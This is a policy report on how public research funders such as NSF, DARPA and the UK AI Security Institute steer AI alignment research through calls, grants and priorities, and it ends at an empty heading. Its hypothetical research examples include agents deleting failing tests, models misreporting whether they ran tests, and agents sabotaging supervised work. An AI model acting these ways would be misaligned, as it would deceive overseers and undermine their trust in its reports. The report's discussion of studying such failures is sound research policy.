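# How Public Research Funding Programs Steer Alignment-Relevant AI Research

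## How a public grant is made, and what counts as steering

Governments pay for much of the research that universities do, but they seldom assign scientists specific questions. A public agency announces that money is available, researchers submit proposals, and the agency funds the ones it prefers. Some of this money now goes to research on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act "according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". That wording comes from The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million backed by several governments, companies and charities. An agency that wants more alignment research can spend more on it. It is harder to establish whether researchers then study different questions from the ones they would have studied anyway, and the answer depends on the steps between a government's budget and a published paper.

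Alignment-relevant research covers questions about agents, interaction and safety. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. If an agent makes eighty edits to repair one fault in a company's software, a researcher on agents wants to know whether the sixtieth edit still helps with the repair, or whether the agent has begun deleting the tests it keeps failing. Research on interaction concerns the person in charge, such as whether a pharmacist who approves two hundred AI-drafted prescriptions in a shift will notice the one wrong dose. Safety researchers look for guarantees, or at least predictions. They might try to prove that a warehouse robot will never exceed a set speed near people, even after it has learned from a month of work. Michael Littman, a division director at the US National Science Foundation, described the aim of the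 foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program as a system that "will continue to be safe even as it learns", in GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. Plenty of AI research falls outside these areas, such as work on making agents cheaper to run, which has no bearing on whether they do what people intend.

The main public funders work in different ways. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports nearly every science and has no in-house researchers building AI systems. It put over $800 million into AI in fiscal 2023, GovCIO Media reported. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, pays teams to reach technical goals that a program manager sets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models and gives grants to outside researchers. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention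 Agency (ARIA) borrows DARPA's idea of letting one person design a program and pick its teams. The European Union funds research mostly through Horizon Europe (2021–2027), which combines calls on named topics with grants for questions researchers propose themselves.

### From budget to paper

A computer scientist at an American university who wants to study whether programmers notice when an AI agent oversteps its task can apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for a grant. Congress votes NSF a budget, and the White House tells agencies what it wants from their budgets. NSF then writes calls, which are published invitations to apply, also known as solicitations or notices of funding opportunity. In August 2026, NSF released 12 calls at once, worth over $1.5 billion, and presented them as a response to a White House memorandum on research priorities.

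A targeted call names its topic. NSF's *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery (AI Datasets)* (2026) is one, and the computer scientist's study of programmers would not fit it. An open call accepts any topic within a broad field. The largest open call in computing, NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), covers "all aspects of computing" and offers up to $280 million a year for an estimated 400 to 600 awards. The study of programmers could go to its Human-Centered Computing program, a study of how agents cope with realistic surroundings to Robust Intelligence, and a method for proving that software behaves correctly to Software and Hardware Foundations. The estimate of awards may prove too high, since *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by September 2026 NSF had issued over 40 percent fewer research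 grants than in recent years.

A funder can use a targeted call to draw researchers toward a question before anyone applies, while with an open call it has to choose among the questions applicants propose. The distinction is blurry in practice. AISI lists priority areas for its Challenge Fund but also welcomes proposals on other topics in AI safety and security. NSF is moving toward open calls. It wants to cut the number of its calls by at least half, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *NSF Plans to Boost Staffing, Halve Grant Solicitations*, and the official running the agency has said that the remaining calls will be broader (van Deelen, 2026). Naming fewer topics would leave more of the choice to the people who judge the proposals.

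NSF gives applicants at least 90 days to write a proposal. In the open computing call, a researcher may appear on at most two proposals in any twelve months, so a proposal on one subject leaves less room for proposals on others. The budget may reach $1 million over four years, though NSF expects most projects to cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year.

The proposal then goes to a program officer, the agency employee who runs the call. The officer can return it without review if it does not respond to the call. Otherwise the officer chooses outside experts to judge the proposal's intellectual merit and likely benefit to society, either in separate written reviews or as a panel that discusses and scores a batch of proposals. NSF long asked for at least three reviewers, but since December 2025 two have been enough, and one of them may be an NSF employee, under NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes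 to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025). NSF made the change because of a reduced workforce and a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown, according to the staff memorandum reproduced in full in University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process* (2025). NSF also announced in the memorandum that officers would be able to recommend an award without a panel discussion when the written reviews support one.

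Reviewers advise the program officer, who recommends which proposals to fund. According to NSF, a proposal with only "excellent" scores may still be declined, and one with mixed scores may be funded, because the officer is also assembling a portfolio. The officer may want different approaches to the same question, a risky idea with large potential benefits, or more people in a new area. Small exploratory grants, which now go up to $400,000, receive no outside review.

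A division director has to agree with the officer's recommendation, and then a grants officer checks the business side and signs. Only the grants officer's signature commits the government. The White House's *Executive Order 14332—Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025) also requires senior political appointees to approve new calls and to review awards before agencies issue them, using "their independent judgment", with peer review remaining advisory. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed writing this review into the regulations that govern federal grants. Congress has barred the office from finalizing the rule through December 11, 2026, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which opposes the rule. The bar leaves the 2025 order in place.

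NSF tries to answer within six months of receiving a proposal, and universities generally receive their awards about 30 days after the recommendation. Including the 90 days for writing, the wait for money is about ten months for a researcher who starts on the day a call appears. The project then runs for three or four years. The computer scientist hires doctoral students, watches programmers work with AI agents, and publishes papers that acknowledge the grant by number. The last of these papers may well appear five years after the call.

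When the money runs out, the researcher can apply again. NSF has had a shorter process for renewals based on past accomplishments, but a draft of its new rules would abolish it and require the standard process for every renewal, according to the University of Michigan (2026). Federal rules already let an agency end a grant early, where the law permits, if the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration has terminated billions of dollars' worth of grants, often by invoking the termination provisions in the grant agreements.

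### Grants and milestone contracts

How far a funder can direct the work after making an award depends on the award's legal form. Under U.S. law, the government uses a contract to buy something for its own use. A grant supports a public purpose, and the U.S. Code (2021) reserves it for cases where "substantial involvement is not expected" from the agency during the work. The Department of Energy's *Grants/Contracts Differences* explains that a cooperative agreement has the same purpose as a grant, but the agency expects to be substantially involved. Colorado State University's comparison for its researchers lists the sponsor's involvement in the scope of work as "none" for grants and "substantial" for contracts.

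If the computer scientist finds in the second year that programmers miss almost everything, and wants to study why, a grant usually allows it, although changing the project's basic objective requires the agency's consent. Under a milestone contract, the funder specifies what the team must demonstrate and by when, then pays, revises the plan or stops depending on what the team delivers. DARPA runs much of its research this way. Grant funders therefore have to do most of their steering before the award, while funders that use milestone contracts can keep steering afterwards.

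Researchers cannot always tell from an agreement's name which of these they have signed. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project but normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports against milestones. Institute staff also work with shortlisted applicants to revise their proposals before the final decision. This is much more control than an NSF grantee would be used to. Eos (2026) reported that NSF is setting up research organizations called X-Labs under a separate legal authority that allows funding outside standard grants and cooperative agreements.

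Ordinary American grants are changing too, because the 2025 executive order tells agencies to add terms that let them end a grant "for convenience", as government purchasing contracts commonly do. These terms let an agency stop a project whose subject has fallen out of favor, but they don't give it a say in what the team does instead, as a milestone contract would.

### What would have happened otherwise

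A funder steers research when its actions lead researchers to study different questions than they otherwise would have. It can steer them toward a subject or away from one. For example, an agency that terminates the grant on programmers and AI agents has steered the team if the team then drops the subject, but has steered it little or not at all if the team continues with a company's money.

Steering is hard to establish because nobody can observe what researchers would have done without the call. Some funders ask applicants about this; the AI Security Institute, for example, wants proposals for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right question, but applicants have a strong incentive to say that their research depends on the funding.

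Papers funded through a call fall into four groups. Some are by researchers who switched topic for the money, such as a specialist in website design who now studies the supervision of AI agents. Others are by newcomers, typically doctoral students who would have taken jobs outside research without the grant. A third group continues existing work that would otherwise have stopped for lack of funds. This counts as steering even though nobody changes direction, because the call keeps researchers working on the question. The rest is work that the same people would have done anyway with other money, relabeled in the words of the call. Relabeling need not be dishonest, since a researcher who has studied trust in autopilots for ten years can truthfully call that research on human oversight of AI. But it isn't steering, because the call changed only how the research is described.

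An invented example shows how much this matters. A funder spends $20 million on a targeted call about human supervision of AI agents, and five years later 100 papers acknowledge its grants. Imagine that someone could find out what each author would have done without the call:

| Group (invented numbers) | Without the call | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched topic | The authors study something else | 20 |
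| Newcomers | The authors are not in research | 15 |
| Continued work | The project stops for lack of money | 10 |
| Relabeled work | The same papers appear under other descriptions | 55 |

The funder's annual report will count 100 papers, but the call steered only 45, so the report overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.2. The cost rises from $200,000 per paper to about $444,000 per paper that is on this subject because of the call.

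Even 45 may be too high if the goal was more alignment-relevant research of every kind. Suppose 8 of the 20 papers by switchers replaced papers they would otherwise have written on proving software safe. Research on supervising agents then gained 45 papers, but alignment-relevant research as a whole gained 37. Funding relabeled work also frees whoever would have paid for those 55 papers to pay for something else, but counting the call's papers does not measure this effect.

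Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grants, so the nearest practical substitute is a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed funding. If the funded teams publish 100 papers on supervision over five years and an equal number of these rejected teams publish 55, the difference of 45 is a fair estimate of the grants' effect. But this comparison can underestimate steering, because the rejected teams also read the call for proposals. Suppose they publish 60 papers, 5 of them only because writing the proposal got them interested. The estimate drops to 40, although the call steered those 5 papers as well as the 45. Counting papers by keyword, the cheapest method and a common one, overestimates steering because it can't distinguish a new project from an old one with new words in its abstract.

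## Who sets the priorities before a call is written

The program officer who writes a targeted call rarely chooses its topic alone. Before an agency issues a call on human oversight of AI, someone has to persuade it that the subject deserves its own funding. In the United States, those who do this include White House officials, members of Congress, advocacy groups, foundations and AI companies.

### The White House

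The White House sends federal agencies a memorandum on research priorities to guide their next budget requests. Russell Vought, the head of its budget office, and Michael Kratsios, its science adviser, signed the two most recent memoranda, which cover fiscal 2027 (which began in October 2026) and fiscal 2028.

Interpretability, the study of why an AI model produces the outputs it does, was a priority for fiscal 2027. In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Kratsios (2025) asked agencies to emphasize research on "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems," their resistance to attack, and better ways to measure their reliability. The eight-page memorandum attaches no money to these requests and covers them in two sentences, which also include more efficient AI techniques and datasets for training models. An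 NSF official who wanted a call on interpretability could still cite the memorandum.

Ten months later, Kratsios and Vought (2026), in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, instead treated AI mainly as a tool for other sciences. They told agencies to make a central priority of the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The AI work they wanted funded was using AI to make discoveries, building models for particular sciences, preparing scientific data and automating laboratories. They presented the mission as an alternative to "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". The 14-page document does not mention interpretability, AI alignment or AI safety. The closest items are the mathematics of control, software verification for fields such as fusion and space, and robots that operate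 reliably in the real world.

Agencies were already funding work in the same direction. The day after the date on the memorandum, Kratsios announced that agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission and selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The NSF's August call for AI datasets also fits the new list.

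Agencies need only consider the memorandum "as appropriate", and researchers can still propose interpretability work to open calls. The omission of interpretability matters more for targeted calls, because an official who wants to issue one on the topic can no longer cite the memorandum for support, and senior political appointees must now approve new calls.

It is less clear that the argument about crowding applies to interpretability. Kratsios and Vought did not identify the crowded subfields, and they also told agencies to favor work that industry is unlikely to do on its own. AI companies do study interpretability, but DARPA's report *AI Forge* (2026), published a month before the memorandum, argued that the problems the agency cares about in interpretability, control and robustness are underfunded because they lack "immediate commercial payoff." If DARPA is right, a policy of avoiding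 crowded subfields would be a reason to fund this research.

The AI Forge research program began with a request from the White House. In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* included a section on investing in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". According to Breaking Defense, the section responded to a concern that developers often cannot explain a model's output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan called for DARPA to lead a technology program with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It also called for hackathons in which outside experts would test AI systems, and for the three areas to have priority in a coming national plan for AI research, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*.

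*National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the Action Plan. The plan does include several subjects that usually go under that name. The administration disliked the label but still wanted some of the research if it served national security. Someone searching federal priorities for "safety" or "alignment" would therefore miss the most relevant request.

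The program took almost a year to appear. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a January hearing, listed several actions in line with the Action Plan, including up to $100 million for remotely operated laboratories, but no interpretability program. The committee could cite only one step toward the national research plan, a request for public input from April 2025, three months before the Action Plan came out. DARPA held its planning workshop for AI Forge in January 2026 and published its list of research problems in June.

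DARPA set out fifteen problems, five each in interpretability, control and robustness. In one, researchers would trace a failure to its cause after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals. In another, they would build models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person for guidance. A third concerns containing AI agents whose learned goals may differ from those of their operators. Most alignment researchers would recognize these as their own problems. But DARPA settled some questions in advance because of its military purpose. It took the position that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning after deployment outweigh the risks, and asked researchers to make such systems secure. A team that wanted to test that position would need other funding.

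AI Forge is small so far. GovSignals, which runs the program's online platform, reports in *About AI Forge* that 129 institutions had joined by August 2026 but no project was active. First-round projects last twelve months and are capped at $1.5 million each, including overhead. If all 129 institutions won the maximum, the round would cost about $194 million, less than 4 percent of what agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission.

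The Action Plan's request may have led to a program because it named a lead agency, whereas the memorandum for fiscal 2027 asked every agency to prioritize interpretability but made none responsible for it. One case can't establish this, but when a named agency has a specific task, Congress and outside groups can at least check whether it was done.

### Congress and the groups that lobby it

Congress can create a research program by law. It can also urge an agency to study something through a "soft earmark", a passage in the report accompanying a spending bill. Agencies take these passages seriously even though they don't have the force of law. The economist Deepak Hegde says in NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding* (2014) that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, "has to pay attention to what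 the appropriators in Congress want" because it depends on them for money.

The best measurements of this pressure come from medicine. In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015), Hegde and Sampat studied 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008. They collected the lobbying disclosures of 52 organizations, such as the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, and compared lobbying spending with soft earmarks and then with new NIH grants. Their model compares each disease with itself over time, so lasting differences between diseases, such as one being far deadlier, cannot explain any link they found. They also adjusted for yearly changes in deaths, hospital use and scientific publications.

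When lobbying for a disease increased, soft earmarks for it tended to increase the next year, and more earmarks were followed by more money from NIH's targeted calls. On a logarithmic scale, Hegde and Sampat estimated the relationship between earmarks and funding at 0.165 for grants from targeted calls and 0.047 for grants on questions researchers proposed themselves. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Once they accounted for earmarks, lobbying had no detectable relationship with funding, which suggests that lobbying groups got results by persuading Congress rather than NIH directly.

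Lobbying and earmarks had a modest total effect, influencing roughly 3 to 15 percent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*. Targeted mechanisms account for less than a third of NIH's grants, and Hegde and Sampat found no clear influence on the rest.

However, the difference between the two channels could plausibly be due to chance. The estimates differ by 0.118, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.074 if the estimates are independent. Scientific advances could also explain some of the pattern. In 1999 researchers identified the gene behind Rett syndrome, a severe disorder of brain development, and publications on the disease rose from 52 that year to 122 in 2001. A discovery like this gives parents a reason to lobby, but it also gives NIH staff a reason to issue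 a call without any lobbying. Adjusting for publications only partly solves this problem.

Even if lobbying does affect funding, the money may go to worthwhile research. Hegde and Sampat found that lobbying rose with the burden of a disease, and that it was more likely to be associated with a change in funding where the science was promising. They concluded that lobbyists may be giving Congress useful information.

 

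Money for particular universities looks worse. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* found that the average university with a senator from its state on the Senate Appropriations Committee got back $11 to $17 for each dollar it spent on lobbying, and one with a representative on the House Appropriations Committee got back $20 to $36. Universities without such a member got back roughly nothing. A committee seat does not indicate the quality of a university's research. These earmarks fund an institution rather than encourage research on a subject, so they are only loosely comparable to earmarks for diseases.

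Advocates can also change how Congress thinks about priorities in general. Best (2012), in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, followed 53 diseases over 19 years and found that advocacy changed the distribution of funding, changed whom people saw as its beneficiaries, and promoted measures for comparing diseases on a common scale.

Agency staff then decide how to act on these requests. For *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers asked NIH staff where the topics of targeted calls come from. They described political requests, which congressional aides often reinforce with phone calls and visits, and "portfolio gaps", areas where NIH had no active grants. Staff often combine the two. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for research on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for countermeasures against many pathogens. Zika researchers therefore had to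 compete with people working on drug-resistant bacteria.

AI research has its own advocates, such as the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization that has argued for federal agreements with AI companies and research groups to carry out interpretability research. The Action Plan could draw on more than 10,000 public comments, so its overlap with the federation's requests is weak evidence that one caused the other. If Hegde and Sampat are right that pressure from Congress works mainly through targeted calls, NSF's plan to halve its number of calls would also give advocates fewer opportunities to influence funding.

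### Donors and companies

Some outside groups pay part of a program's cost. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave NSF $5 million to fund researchers through NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. The foundation made the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Companies sometimes contribute much more. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, is providing $77 million for a set of open AI models for science, and NSF is providing $75 million, according to the House Science Committee.

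The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute leads, has more backers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) named the AI company Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. The public backers included Canada's AI Safety Institute, the UK's main research funding agency and ARIA. The fund began with over £15 million. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits, but the government did not say how much the other backers contributed.

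Critics of private money in public science worry that donors will set an agenda that voters are paying for. The concern is older than modern AI. *Billionaires with big ideas are privatizing American science* described a group of about 40 science donors with combined assets of over $250 billion. A donor can influence how public money is spent as well as its own. Suppose a foundation offers an agency $5 million for a new program on the condition that the agency matches it. If the agency takes its half from other computing research, the foundation has chosen the subject of $10 million of research while paying for half of it.

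AI companies raise a further problem because they sell the systems under study. Anthropic and the public both benefit from a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, but their interests may differ on research that could show a profitable product is too dangerous to sell. Computing credits could also tilt a program toward experiments on large models and away from mathematical work, which needs little computing.

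Supporters reply that co-funders add money to subjects that governments have neglected. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" when the UK government announced the fund. The latest American priorities omit alignment, which partly supports this claim of neglect. But a foundation that cares about AI risk could have paid the same researchers directly, in which case going through NSF adds little money to the field. The main gains are then NSF's reviewers and its reach among academics who would never apply to the foundation.

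Adding money to a neglected subject is itself a form of influence, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Who chooses the questions within the subject matters more, but there is little public evidence about this for the two co-funded safety programs. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant, it did not describe any role its staff had in writing NSF's call. The UK government said that an expert advisory board would guide the Alignment Project, and one of the board's seven members worked at Google DeepMind. The government did not identify who drafted the research agenda.

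The clearest evidence of company influence comes from AI Forge. DARPA reports that eight leading AI companies joined AI officials from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies at the January 2026 workshop where participants reached consensus on the program's research problems. On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA tells AI companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". Companies can therefore help design the tests that their own products may have to pass. They know more than anyone about how these products fail, which is a good reason to consult them, but their stake in the results is a reason to let people without one make the final choice of problems. Rules about donations would not address this influence, because it comes from taking part in the workshop.

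### Europe and China

Vought and Kratsios dropped interpretability from their list in ten months, and the change took two signatures. A similar change would be harder in the European Union. The European Commission drafts Horizon Europe's work programs, which list the topics of coming calls and usually cover two years. It consults industry and researchers, and delegates from the member states comment on drafts and then vote on the final text. A topic that gets through has usually survived objections from several governments, so it tends to be broad, but it is also hard for one official to remove.

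European companies have a formal role in setting priorities through a standing body, whereas the companies at DARPA's workshop came by invitation. For AI, this body is an association of companies and research organizations that publishes its own research agenda. The 2023–2024 work program included a topic on "Explainable and Robust AI" under the Commission's partnership with the association.

The European Research Council (ERC), which spends about a sixth of Horizon Europe's budget, chooses almost no research topics in advance. A council of scientists sets its rules and leaves the topics to applicants. The European Commission formally adopts the scientists' work program and can depart from it only if the program conflicts with the law governing the fund. Governments and companies cannot add priority topics because the ERC has no list of them. The drawback is that nobody can use the fund to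 fill a gap in research. If no strong researcher proposes a project on supervising AI agents, the ERC will not fund one.

China's National Natural Science Foundation uses both approaches. Each year it publishes a guide to what it will fund. In its General Program, researchers propose their own questions within the fields in the guide. For its larger Key Program grants, the foundation's departments consult expert committees and list the research directions they want. Since 2024, applicants have had to label their projects as free exploration or goal-oriented research.

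The foundation also runs major research plans, which are multiyear programs with a single goal and their own guides. One plan, from the early 2020s, covers explainable and general-purpose methods for the next generation of AI. It supports work on why deep learning succeeds, on making its "black box" models understandable, and on applying AI to science. Chinese researchers had this program on explainable AI several years before DARPA published its list for AI Forge.

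## How the wording of a call selects research questions

Once a subject has political support, program officers turn it into a call that researchers can answer. They decide which questions fall under the subject, what evidence a proposal must promise, what to exclude, how much a project may cost and who may apply. Each of these decisions removes research questions before any reviewer sees a proposal. An agency can count the proposals it returns unread, but not the researchers, probably far more numerous, who read the call, saw that their question didn't fit, and rewrote it or gave up.

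Two NSF calls and one British fund all accept some work on AI safety, but their wording differs so much that a researcher would have to write three quite different proposals for the same idea.

### A call that required guarantees

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two rounds for research on systems that include machine learning, such as self-driving cars and medical software. Applicants had to state in plain English what "end-to-end" safety meant for their system as a whole, not only for the part that learns. They had to list the conditions under which the system would be safe, propose an automated or partly automated way to measure its safety, and plan to check the result through simulation, prototypes and work with a real system.

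NSF conceded that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible". Instead of a proof that covered every case, a team could offer statistical evidence from realistic but pessimistic test conditions. For example, a hypothetical team might promise that a delivery robot will stop for pedestrians in all but one of 100,000 simulated crossings, provided visibility is at least 20 meters.

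NSF enforced this requirement through the proposal format. Every proposal needed separate sections headed "Components," "Rationale," "Safety Plan" and "Validation," and NSF returned proposals without review if one was missing. Reviewers also judged each proposal on the content of these four sections. A researcher who had noticed a strange and worrying behavior in a model, but had no safety property to establish, would have had little to write under "Safety Plan."

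NSF also excluded projects that made a system safer mainly by making it more accurate. This made it harder to relabel accuracy research as safety research, since almost any improvement to an image classifier can be described as a safety improvement. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries too, which ruled out most work on "jailbreaks", the prompts people use to get a chatbot to break its rules.

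The funding limits and eligibility rules narrowed the field further. A team could request up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if it ran experiments on an actual learning-enabled system, so theorists without such a system could request less. Only American universities and nonprofits could apply, which excluded the companies that build the largest models. A researcher could join only one proposal per deadline, even as a consultant, so someone with one idea about robots and another about chatbots had to choose between them.

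In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Eight concern autonomous machines, control or reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). Princeton researchers are building a supervisor that monitors a self-driving car or home robot and intervenes when necessary. A team at Virginia Tech and Berkeley is studying power systems during rare events, and one at the University of Virginia is stress-testing software for autonomous vehicles. A ninth project, at Wisconsin, is about detecting data that differ from a system's usual inputs. Only two focus on generative AI: a Harvard project on theoretical assurances for systems like ChatGPT, and a project at UCLA and Illinois on verifying that AI-generated sequences meet safety constraints.

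The awards closely match the call's demand for evidence, with six of the 11 titles or summaries mentioning guarantees, assurances or verification. The awards match the rest of the call less well. NSF named "reliability under human error" as a kind of safety and wrote that some projects might need to interpret a model's internal logic, but none of the short summaries describes either.

One plausible explanation is that control engineers already knew how to write such a proposal. They had long worked with stated safety properties and assumptions, while people studying chatbots or human supervisors mostly had not. If so, the wording selected researchers who already asked the kind of question NSF wanted, and led few others to change their questions. Timing could also explain the pattern, since NSF posted the call in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the first proposals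 were due in May. Reviewers may also have turned down good proposals on human error or interpretability. Someone would need to read the declined proposals to distinguish between these explanations.

NSF used the same text for a second round, with proposals due in January 2024 and another $10 million budgeted. That round is a fairer test of the wording because researchers had a year beforehand to start projects on large language models. NSF told applicants to begin every title with "SLES," so the program's projects are easy to count, but a count can't distinguish new work from relabeled work.

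NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program has no named successor. NSF lists the call as archived and does not direct readers to another one, though its archived page for *Core Programs (Future CoRe)* does direct them to the latest version. Teams that wanted safety funding in 2023 can still apply to NSF's open computing call, where they compete with everyone else in the field.

### An agenda sorted by discipline

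UK AISI wrote the Alignment Project's agenda for people who don't yet work on alignment. AISI's *Our priority research areas* defines the scope with two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

Under these questions, AISI lists problems by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and suggests that readers go straight to their own field. An economist can therefore start with questions written for economists, without first having to learn the vocabulary of machine learning. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* explains that the fund needs people "who may have never considered this topic before." NSF had left applicants to translate their own ideas into safety guarantees, whereas AISI did much of the translation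 for them.

The agenda is more detailed for some subfields than for others. AISI attributes this to what its own staff and collaborators have worked on, and asks readers not to treat detail as a sign of importance. Applicants may still favor the more detailed subfields, because it is easier to write a proposal about a problem that someone has already laid out. AISI welcomes ideas that are not on the list and points readers to other lists, including those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but applicants had to choose the priority area closest to their proposal.

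The fund's eligibility rules were wider than NSF's. Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply, typically for £50,000 to £1 million. That range can support a single theorist or a team that trains models, and the fund could add computing credits for experiments that most universities can't afford. But AISI limited the subject to ways of reducing "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems," so a project on a robot that fails in fog probably wouldn't have qualified.

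More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. After a shortlist and expert review, the fund chose 60 projects in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The announcement has no count by field, but it describes three projects:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the fund, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning.
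- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. One part of the work asks what an AI system should remember and what it should forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution, which may make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

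Four of the funded projects are Canadian. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that they draw on game theory, statistics and physics.

This is a much wider range of disciplines than among NSF's 11 projects, but that doesn't mean the fund changed more research. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed the training algorithm, and testing it on modern AI models would interest people who have never thought about alignment. The last part, in which the team will examine whether it can steer training toward aligned solutions, is the most likely to owe something to the agenda. The economists look more like newcomers to the subject, but Bergemann and Morris might have turned to AI without the fund. An agenda that lets researchers keep their own methods makes it easier to attract newcomers but also easier for researchers to relabel existing work, and the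 list of winners cannot show how much of each occurred.

The fund's second round has not opened. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that it would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026," though it expected to run other academic grant programs. Any researcher who had spent the spring reshaping a project around the agenda could not submit it to the fund, and may be slower to respond to the next agenda.

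### A call that leaves the question to the applicant

NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025) is the agency's large open call for computing research. It replaced three earlier calls, including one on cyber-physical systems (machines that computers control) and one on technology in communities. It also merged the separate classes for small and medium projects and removed the review criteria specific to those calls, so reviewers now use only NSF's two standard criteria.

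Applicants choose among 11 programs, each with its scope described in only a sentence or two, and begin the proposal title with the program's acronym. Applicants whose work spans programs can list more than one acronym, and program officers may then review the proposal jointly. NSF does not require a safety plan or any particular kind of evidence.

The budget still limits which questions researchers can study. NSF discourages projects from spending more than $300,000 in any year. Paying 100 professional programmers $75 an hour to supervise an AI agent for 40 hours each would take the full $300,000, leaving nothing that year for the students who run the study. The researcher could hire 20 programmers instead, but might then miss a rare failure of supervision. Using students as subjects would mean studying novices rather than professionals.

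### One idea under each call

Consider three projects. In one, a mathematician wants to prove that a learned controller will keep a warehouse robot below a set speed near people. In another, a psychologist wants to know when people supervising an AI agent through a long task stop noticing its mistakes. In the third, a computer scientist gives a model a set of programming jobs and compares its reports with what it did, for instance by checking whether it ran the tests it claims to have run. This is what each would have had to change:

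| Project | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (archived) | Alignment Project (closed) | Future CoRe (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a controller | Good fit; cover the robot's sensors as well, and plan tests | Poor fit; study a system that tries to break its limits | Good fit as it is |
| Study of supervisors | Possible; promise a measurable level of safety | Good fit if the agent sometimes attempts harm | Good fit; keep the study small |
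| Experiment on misreporting | Possible; build a checker with a known error rate | Good fit; add a way to reduce misreporting | Good fit; show that the result applies beyond one product |

The psychologist would have struggled most with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The subject qualified because NSF counted reliability under human error as safety, but the psychologist would have had to define the person and the agent as one system and promise, for example, that the pair would let through no more than one harmful edit in 1,000. The proposal would also have needed assumptions about how tired the supervisor was and a tool to estimate whether the pair met that limit. The original question, when people stop noticing, would have become one step in building the tool. This work might be more useful to a company that wants to deploy agents, but the psychologist would have had to commit to a solution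 before anyone understood the problem.

The computer scientist could have quoted NSF's list of dangerous failures, which included "competently achieving unintended objectives." The proposal would also have needed a method for catching false reports and evidence of how often the method fails, because finding that a model misreports 8 percent of its jobs does not establish a safety property.

Under the Alignment Project, the psychologist's study would change in another way. AISI asks about systems that may attempt harmful actions, so the natural design has an agent that occasionally sabotages the work. People who miss accidental mistakes may catch sabotage, or the reverse, so the study could show how well people supervise a hostile agent without showing how well they supervise a careless one, which may be the more common problem.

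Future CoRe requires the fewest changes, since each of the three projects fits the scope of at least one of its programs. But the projects have to compete for funding with proposals on databases or wireless networks, or at least with the other proposals in their program.

### NSF's letter on AI agents

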